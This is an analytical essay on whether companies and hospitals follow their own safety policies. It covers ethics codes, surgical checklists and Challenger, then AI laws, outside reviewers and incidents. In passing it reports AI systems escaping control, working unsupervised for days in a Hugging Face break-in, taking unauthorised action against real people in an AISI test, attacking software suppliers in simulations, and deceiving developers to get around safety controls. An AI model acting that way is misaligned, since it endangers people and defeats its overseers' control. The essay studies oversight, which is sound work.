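The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influences decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting a job as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

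Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling Volkswagen's emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that would evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

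The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of ten percentage points on one dilemma would usually not have been statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. Participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences for them.

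McNamara and colleagues did find one difference between students: none of the 19 who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, while some of the others said they would. The researchers suggest that showing developers how their choices resemble well-known scandals might work better than a code of ethics. But the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

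### What 79 studies of company codes found

The ACM's code comes from outside the workplace, and an employer can do more to enforce its own code. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of companies' own codes. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak benefit, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% found mixed results. One study suggested that a code could do harm.

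These percentages don't show how likely a code is to work, because the studies measured different things. Some researchers counted a list of values as a code, while others counted only a set of specific rules. Companies also want different things from a code, as they do from compliance and integrity programmes. Reminding staff of existing rules is easier than changing how they behave.

The results also depended on the method. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what happened at work. These surveys tended to produce results favourable to codes, especially when managers were judging their own company's. Only four studies used more or less objective records. One of these examined whether codes were related to the civil actions that federal regulators brought against 485 American manufacturers between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight effect that was not significant.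 Even this result is hard to interpret, since a company may adopt a code because it is already in legal trouble.

A 1982 experiment is closer to a safety reviewer's situation. Participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Some were told that the company's code protected employees who reported the truth to the boss's superior. Their decisions differed by only 3% from those of participants told that the code had no such provision. The researchers concluded that codes have little effect. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the result shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. Even on that reading, the result is discouraging for anyone relying on a code to resist a manager.

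A code may do more when managers support it. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed at work. When he added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it, the full model explained 32% of that behaviour. This is a statistical association, so companies with conscientious managers may have had less misconduct to begin with.

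### The surgical checklist

A checklist resembles a release gate more closely than an ethics code does, because it requires particular people to do particular things before they continue. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops to go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role and confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics in time.

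In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The checklist did change staff behavior. The share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which alone could have prevented many infections. But the hospitals had also appointed local project leaders, trained staff and secured management's support. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). At one hospital, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist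 was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or something unrelated to the checklist could explain this drop.

A much larger test took place in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals quickly adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

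A Norwegian trial had a stronger design than either of these. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Specialties that had not yet started using it served as a comparison, so the researchers were less likely to mistake a general improvement in surgery for an effect of the checklist. The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The 11.5% figure excludes 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist, but the fall was nearly as large when the researchers included them.

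| | Eight hospitals | Norway | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Introduced in random order | Before and after |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 2,212 operations without the checklist, 2,263 with all of it | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
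| How it was introduced | Local leaders, training and management support | Standard lectures and materials | Public reporting of use; training varied by hospital |

### Why Ontario got a different result

Checklist supporters prefer the explanation that many Ontario surgeons didn't really use it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, wrote in an editorial that the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used", as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* He argued that if a form is compulsory, somebody will make sure every box is ticked.

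Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the 2009 study, similarly suspected that a government mandate achieves little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work. He noted that British hospitals had also reported almost universal use of the checklist, but observers found that teams followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases.

In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape contrasted Ontario with a successful project to prevent bloodstream infections in Michigan. Each Michigan hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter promising to supervise the work and meet the team regularly, and the hospitals spent five months on training and data collection before they began. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals said they had used some kind of special programme or education, so the contrast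 is less sharp than the critics suggest.

Gawande also called the Ontario study too small to detect the benefit, which is partly right. Its margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it could have missed a worthwhile improvement, but not one as large as the 2009 study reported. He thought three months was too short a period to judge, but Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

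Another possibility is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. About 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study, and a fifth had eye operations, which are very rarely fatal. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, slightly above the starting rate in the 2009 study, and fell only to 1.58%.

The earlier studies may also have exaggerated the checklist's benefit. Urbach and colleagues note that hospitals that volunteer for research may be unusually keen, and that journals are more likely to publish successes. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three analyses that each pooled many studies and linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. He rated confidence in their results "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and checked for publication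 bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational.

The Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence that a checklist can prevent complications when hospitals introduce it with care. The Ontario study shows that high reported use doesn't guarantee the same benefit. Poor use is the most plausible reason, but nobody watched enough Ontario operations to establish it. This explanation calls for caution, because no result could count against a rule if its supporters blamed every failure on poor use.

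### Safety climate and accidents

An organisation's "safety climate" is the shared sense of how much it really values safety. Researchers usually measure it by asking employees, for example, whether supervisors would accept a delay to fix a hazard. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled earlier studies that compared such answers with injuries at work. A better climate was associated with fewer injuries, but the correlations were modest, at roughly −0.2 to −0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in injuries.

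It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries worsen the climate. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Employees who have seen a colleague hurt may reasonably conclude that their managers don't care much about safety. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate. This fits the research on codes, but it doesn't show that a company could reduce injuries by persuading staff that its managers care.

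### The Challenger launch

Unlike these studies, the 1986 report of the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger accident follows a single decision closely enough to show how an objection can be overruled to keep a launch date. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the rubber seals on the coldest previous flight, which had suffered serious seal damage. The forecast was much colder, and the engineers feared that the seals would be too stiff to contain the hot gas.

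NASA managers challenged the recommendation. One complained that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

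The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe.

After the booster seals were damaged on earlier flights, NASA imposed a formal written constraint in 1985 that should have blocked further launches until the problem was resolved. The manager responsible for the boosters waived it for every subsequent flight, including Challenger's last.

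In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept seal damage as normal because each damaged shuttle had returned safely. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The two accounts differ on how far pressure that night was to blame, but in both, people had the relevant rules and warnings and launched anyway. Challenger is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often managers overrule engineers and nothing goes wrong.

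### How much applies to AI releases

The findings on ethics codes apply best to public AI principles, which also ask individuals to act well without saying who must approve what. They apply less well to a safety framework that requires a named test and a decision by a particular person. The surgical checklist is a better comparison for such a framework, and Ontario's experience with it is a reason to be wary of a developer's own statement that it completed every required test. A team can rush a test or run it at a weak setting and still truthfully record it as done. A report from an outside observer who watches the work, as in British operating theatres, would be better evidence.

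Challenger also has a fairly close parallel in AI. Thiokol's engineers were told it was too late to add a launch criterion, and the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had no criterion to cite. Normalisation is also a risk. If a developer shortens its tests and nothing bad happens, staff may conclude that the longer schedule was unnecessary. However, responsible-AI staff have described more ordinary pressures, such as managers who reward only what they can measure.

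The size of the surgical checklist's effect doesn't predict how much AI safety policies will help. The checklist reminds teams to take steps that other researchers had already shown to be useful, such as giving antibiotics shortly before the first cut. AI developers know much less about which of their tests and safeguards prevent severe harm, so a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still rely on ones that don't.

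Hospitals can also test whether a rule works by counting patient deaths. Haynes and colleagues needed more than 7,000 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, each with a different model, and the catastrophes its framework is meant to prevent have not happened. A short run of safe releases is very weak evidence that a framework works. Even if every release carried a 26% chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance of ten in a row without one.

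Counting is more practical for everyday harms. A company that reviews as many AI products as Microsoft does could introduce a new review rule to its product teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties. It could then compare the complaints and withdrawn features that followed.

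## What makes a company keep to its own policy?

California now requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but that doesn't ensure that they follow them well. Similarly, Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, but that didn't ensure that surgical teams used it well. Outside reviewers, directors, employees, customers and investors can also press a company to follow its policy. So far, public accidents have the clearest record of changing what developers do.

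### The laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk and its safeguards, both of which it chooses itself, as well as its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

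Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it may have depended on whether the models had deceived the company. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September 2026 for advice on extending the duty to loss-of-control events, which suggests that the current definition misses some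 of them.

Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest developer with the full set of duties has about $500 million in annual revenue, or $1.4 million a day, so one day's revenue would cover the maximum fine for a violation. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to delay an important model. A public finding that the company broke the law could cost it much more by damaging its reputation and leading to other lawsuits.

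The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one the governor signed. ARI noted in November 2025 that the legislature's version would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York could then have acted against a company that fully followed its own policy if the policy was bad. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law and left it without a minimum standard for safeguards. The signed act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

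The European Union's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they are doing so. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it against a developer yet.

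### Why a company might promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose a developer usually tests a new model for six weeks. If its framework requires "six weeks" of testing and staff test a model for only five, the company has broken the law. If the framework requires testing for "sufficient time", the company probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording even if the company intended to keep testing for six weeks. Outsiders would then know less about the tests, and an employee who thought five weeks was too short would have no rule to cite.

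Under SB 53, a company's framework must address every topic on the state's list, and the company may not make misleading statements about whether it has complied with it. The company can still loosen any of its rules, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The best evidence that companies respond to this incentive is that OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate legal framework and left important promises about internal use in voluntary documents. OpenAI's timing also suggests this, since it published its legal framework in May 2026, three months after a watchdog group accused it of breaking California law by ignoring a safeguard in its Preparedness Framework. But Anthropic had split its documents before anyone made such an accusation, and OpenAI also wrote its framework to meet European requirements. The companies may have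 wanted to limit their legal exposure, to keep their own policies flexible, or both.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI was the first public test of SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level and was applying the rating as a precaution.

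OpenAI announced several safeguards with the model, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced abilities, according to Fortune (2026). These mostly make it harder for users to misuse the model. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have the required safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

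In its defence, OpenAI said the clause applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one lacked the ability.

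OpenAI may have honestly understood the clause this way, but it published its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute. A legal duty to follow an unclear rule has little force if the company can decide what the rule means while releasing the model that the rule might hold back. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the launch.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California does not appear to have announced any penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026, over this complaint or any other. The state may still be investigating, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean it accepted OpenAI's reading.

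The Hugging Face break-in weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models. The models involved reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Other critics thought the models had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

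No public evidence shows that SB 53 has delayed or changed a release. Johnston called a breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

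### What outside reviewers can see

An outside reviewer can learn things that an attorney general would otherwise learn only by investigating. METR has done this in most detail at Anthropic. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also assessed whether the redactions were justified, including whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's.

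On 3 March, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR expected it to publish in some form. The review may therefore have improved the report, but Anthropic had already released the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's broader risk report that argued the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR again used non-public material, which lets reviewers test a company's reasoning, but they can't easily tell what the company has left out.

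METR also ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A statement like this is useful because readers can't see the removed text.

Redactions mattered more in November, when METR published its findings on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, based on about 11 weeks of internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers needed that analysis to judge whether the acceleration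 was likely to continue.

Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic reportedly reached the same conclusion that month. METR's work may have influenced the company, but there is no public evidence that it did, and Anthropic was preparing its own analysis.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that the announcement followed concerns about developers having too much influence over reviews of their own work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike a bank, which has to admit its inspectors, Anthropic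 chose to invite METR. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but developers give it free use of their models.

The table compares outside reviewers' access and their freedom to publish. None of them has the power to block a release.

| Reviewer | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | METR decides, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
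| Anthropic's middle tier of reviewers | More information than the lowest tier | The reviewer can publish without approval |
| SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | The institute publishes many of its findings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models under voluntary agreements | The administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026 |

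California has started to regulate auditors without making developers hire one. Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, had provisions on third-party audits, but SB 53 has none. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 set up a register of AI auditors and a system for the state to accredit some of them. From 2029, registered auditors may not check their own earlier work or take jobs where a financial interest could affect their judgement. A developer that pays for an audit may be able to use it in its defence if someone sues over harm from a model, which gives developers some reason to get audited voluntarily. Newsom also asked for advice on placing accredited auditors inside AI companies.

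### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute has a good record of improving AI companies' safeguards. The institute, which has about 100 employees, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its staff got around the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads this work, said companies try to fix the problems and report back. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside testing changes models, but it doesn't show that any developer has postponed a release because of the testing.

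The institute has no legal right to test models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In a letter that month, it had noted that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A developer that wanted to keep its promise of outside testing could therefore have been unable to use the most experienced government tester.

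Test results can also come too late to affect a launch. On 28 September, the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier.

The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to the developers whose models it could test, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the centre played only a small part in the government's decisions about Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the restrictions on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, on whom the centre's tests had little influence. The US government has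 therefore changed releases more directly than Britain has, but not by having its testers check whether companies followed their own policies.

In August, the White House talked with several developers about a voluntary framework for testing models but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It makes sense to keep some tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But if the standard is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a model met it.

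*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AISI on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because dangers now emerge during development. It proposes that the institute work with developers on better practices, which could later become formal technical standards, but says the institute does not want to impose requirements. Shared standards would make it harder for a company to choose an unusually weak test, but the company could still ignore the result.

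### Directors, officers and staff

People inside a company can intervene before a release. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to launch, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. No public record appears to show a board using its powers under a safety framework to stop a release. Directors may sometimes have settled problems privately, but they depend on executives to tell them about any. Altman reportedly failed to tell OpenAI's board when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

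A named officer responsible for the policy has a more routine influence. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's filters suggests that having one kept several departments working on the same goal. Such an officer can make sure that staff run a test and record the result, but the role doesn't give them the authority to overrule a chief executive.

In 2026, the White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary Joint Commitment that combines several of these checks. Each company promises to set up internal controls, give a team the power to make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break these public promises. The commitment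 also gives the internal team somewhere to take complaints that executives ignore. But it doesn't make clear when the government could intervene.

Employees can also go outside the company. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award them legal fees. If the employee shows that a violation was more likely than not, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

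With these protections, employees could disclose records that outsiders lack, such as an email showing that managers cut a required test to meet a launch date. No public case under SB 53 seems to have produced such records yet. Before 2026, objections from OpenAI staff mostly became public after the launches they concerned, when they could affect only later decisions.

### Customers, investors and accidents

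Customers have little reason to enforce a policy on severe risks. When a filter blocks a biologist's harmless question, the biologist goes without an answer, while everyone shares the benefit of stopping a terrorist. This helps explain why Anthropic's competitors can attract customers by advertising more permissive models. Customers are more likely to insist on protections that benefit them directly, such as the patient-data terms that led CommonSpirit to drop a vendor.

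The US government is a large enough customer to influence whether companies keep to their safety policies. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review of their models before winning federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A company that failed the review would then lose money. But it might persuade officials to make the review easier, particularly if the government wanted to buy its model.

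Investors' influence is harder to judge. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its training delay, so investors don't always punish caution. The risk of being sued for misleading investors gives a company a reason to disclose that it has weakened a policy, but not necessarily to keep the stronger one.

Accidents have had a more visible effect. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, apparently before it had concluded that its framework might require a halt. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of its own tests took unauthorised action against real people. The institute resumed most of its work only after limiting internet access and adding live monitoring.

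The accidents have also led governments to act. Britain plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. One is to start or resume training only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. OpenAI's leaders were presumably satisfied when they restarted training in August, but another model escaped three weeks later.

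An accident can persuade people who ignored a written warning, because nobody can dismiss it as hypothetical. But the pressure it creates may fade as news coverage declines, and a company can't wait for an accident to reveal a danger that could kill thousands of people.

### Trust, verification and binding limits

The main case for California's approach is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which governments can use to check the companies' claims and write better laws later. The idea comes from *The California Report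 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which guided the state's approach.

Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it learns about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with an interest in its recommendations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. They finished their work on the report before moving, and the stronger checks it calls for would not reduce the demands on developers.

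California currently leaves independent audits optional, so it relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The Carnegie argument would be much stronger if audits were compulsory.

People who want binding limits object that verification can't fix a bad policy, since a company could promise very little and still pass every audit. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce minimum standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024) considered voluntary frameworks worthwhile but warned that they could reduce the pressure for regulation by making companies look responsible. Amodei has also argued for giving the government the power to block model releases, according to his reply to Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced. A uniform limit would ease the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause,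 because a careful company would no longer have to stop alone.

Others worry that strict rules would produce paperwork without making models safer. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that even voluntary standards could do harm if people pressed companies to follow them too soon. He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tests in practice and improves. On this view, critics should focus less on a policy's rigor and more on whether the company keeps revising it and resolves its open questions. Karnofsky has since applied this approach at Anthropic.

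His argument is strongest against detailed technical rules. A 2024 law that fixed the score a model had to get on a biology test would be useless now, because models pass most of the quick tests. His argument is weaker against audits that check facts. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it listed, with the settings it described, before the release, without deciding which tests are best. Staff would have to keep records and spend time with the auditor, but a company that had followed its policy should already have most of the records. Such an audit would catch a company that broke a clear promise, but only a minimum standard could reach a company that had carefully avoided making clear promises.
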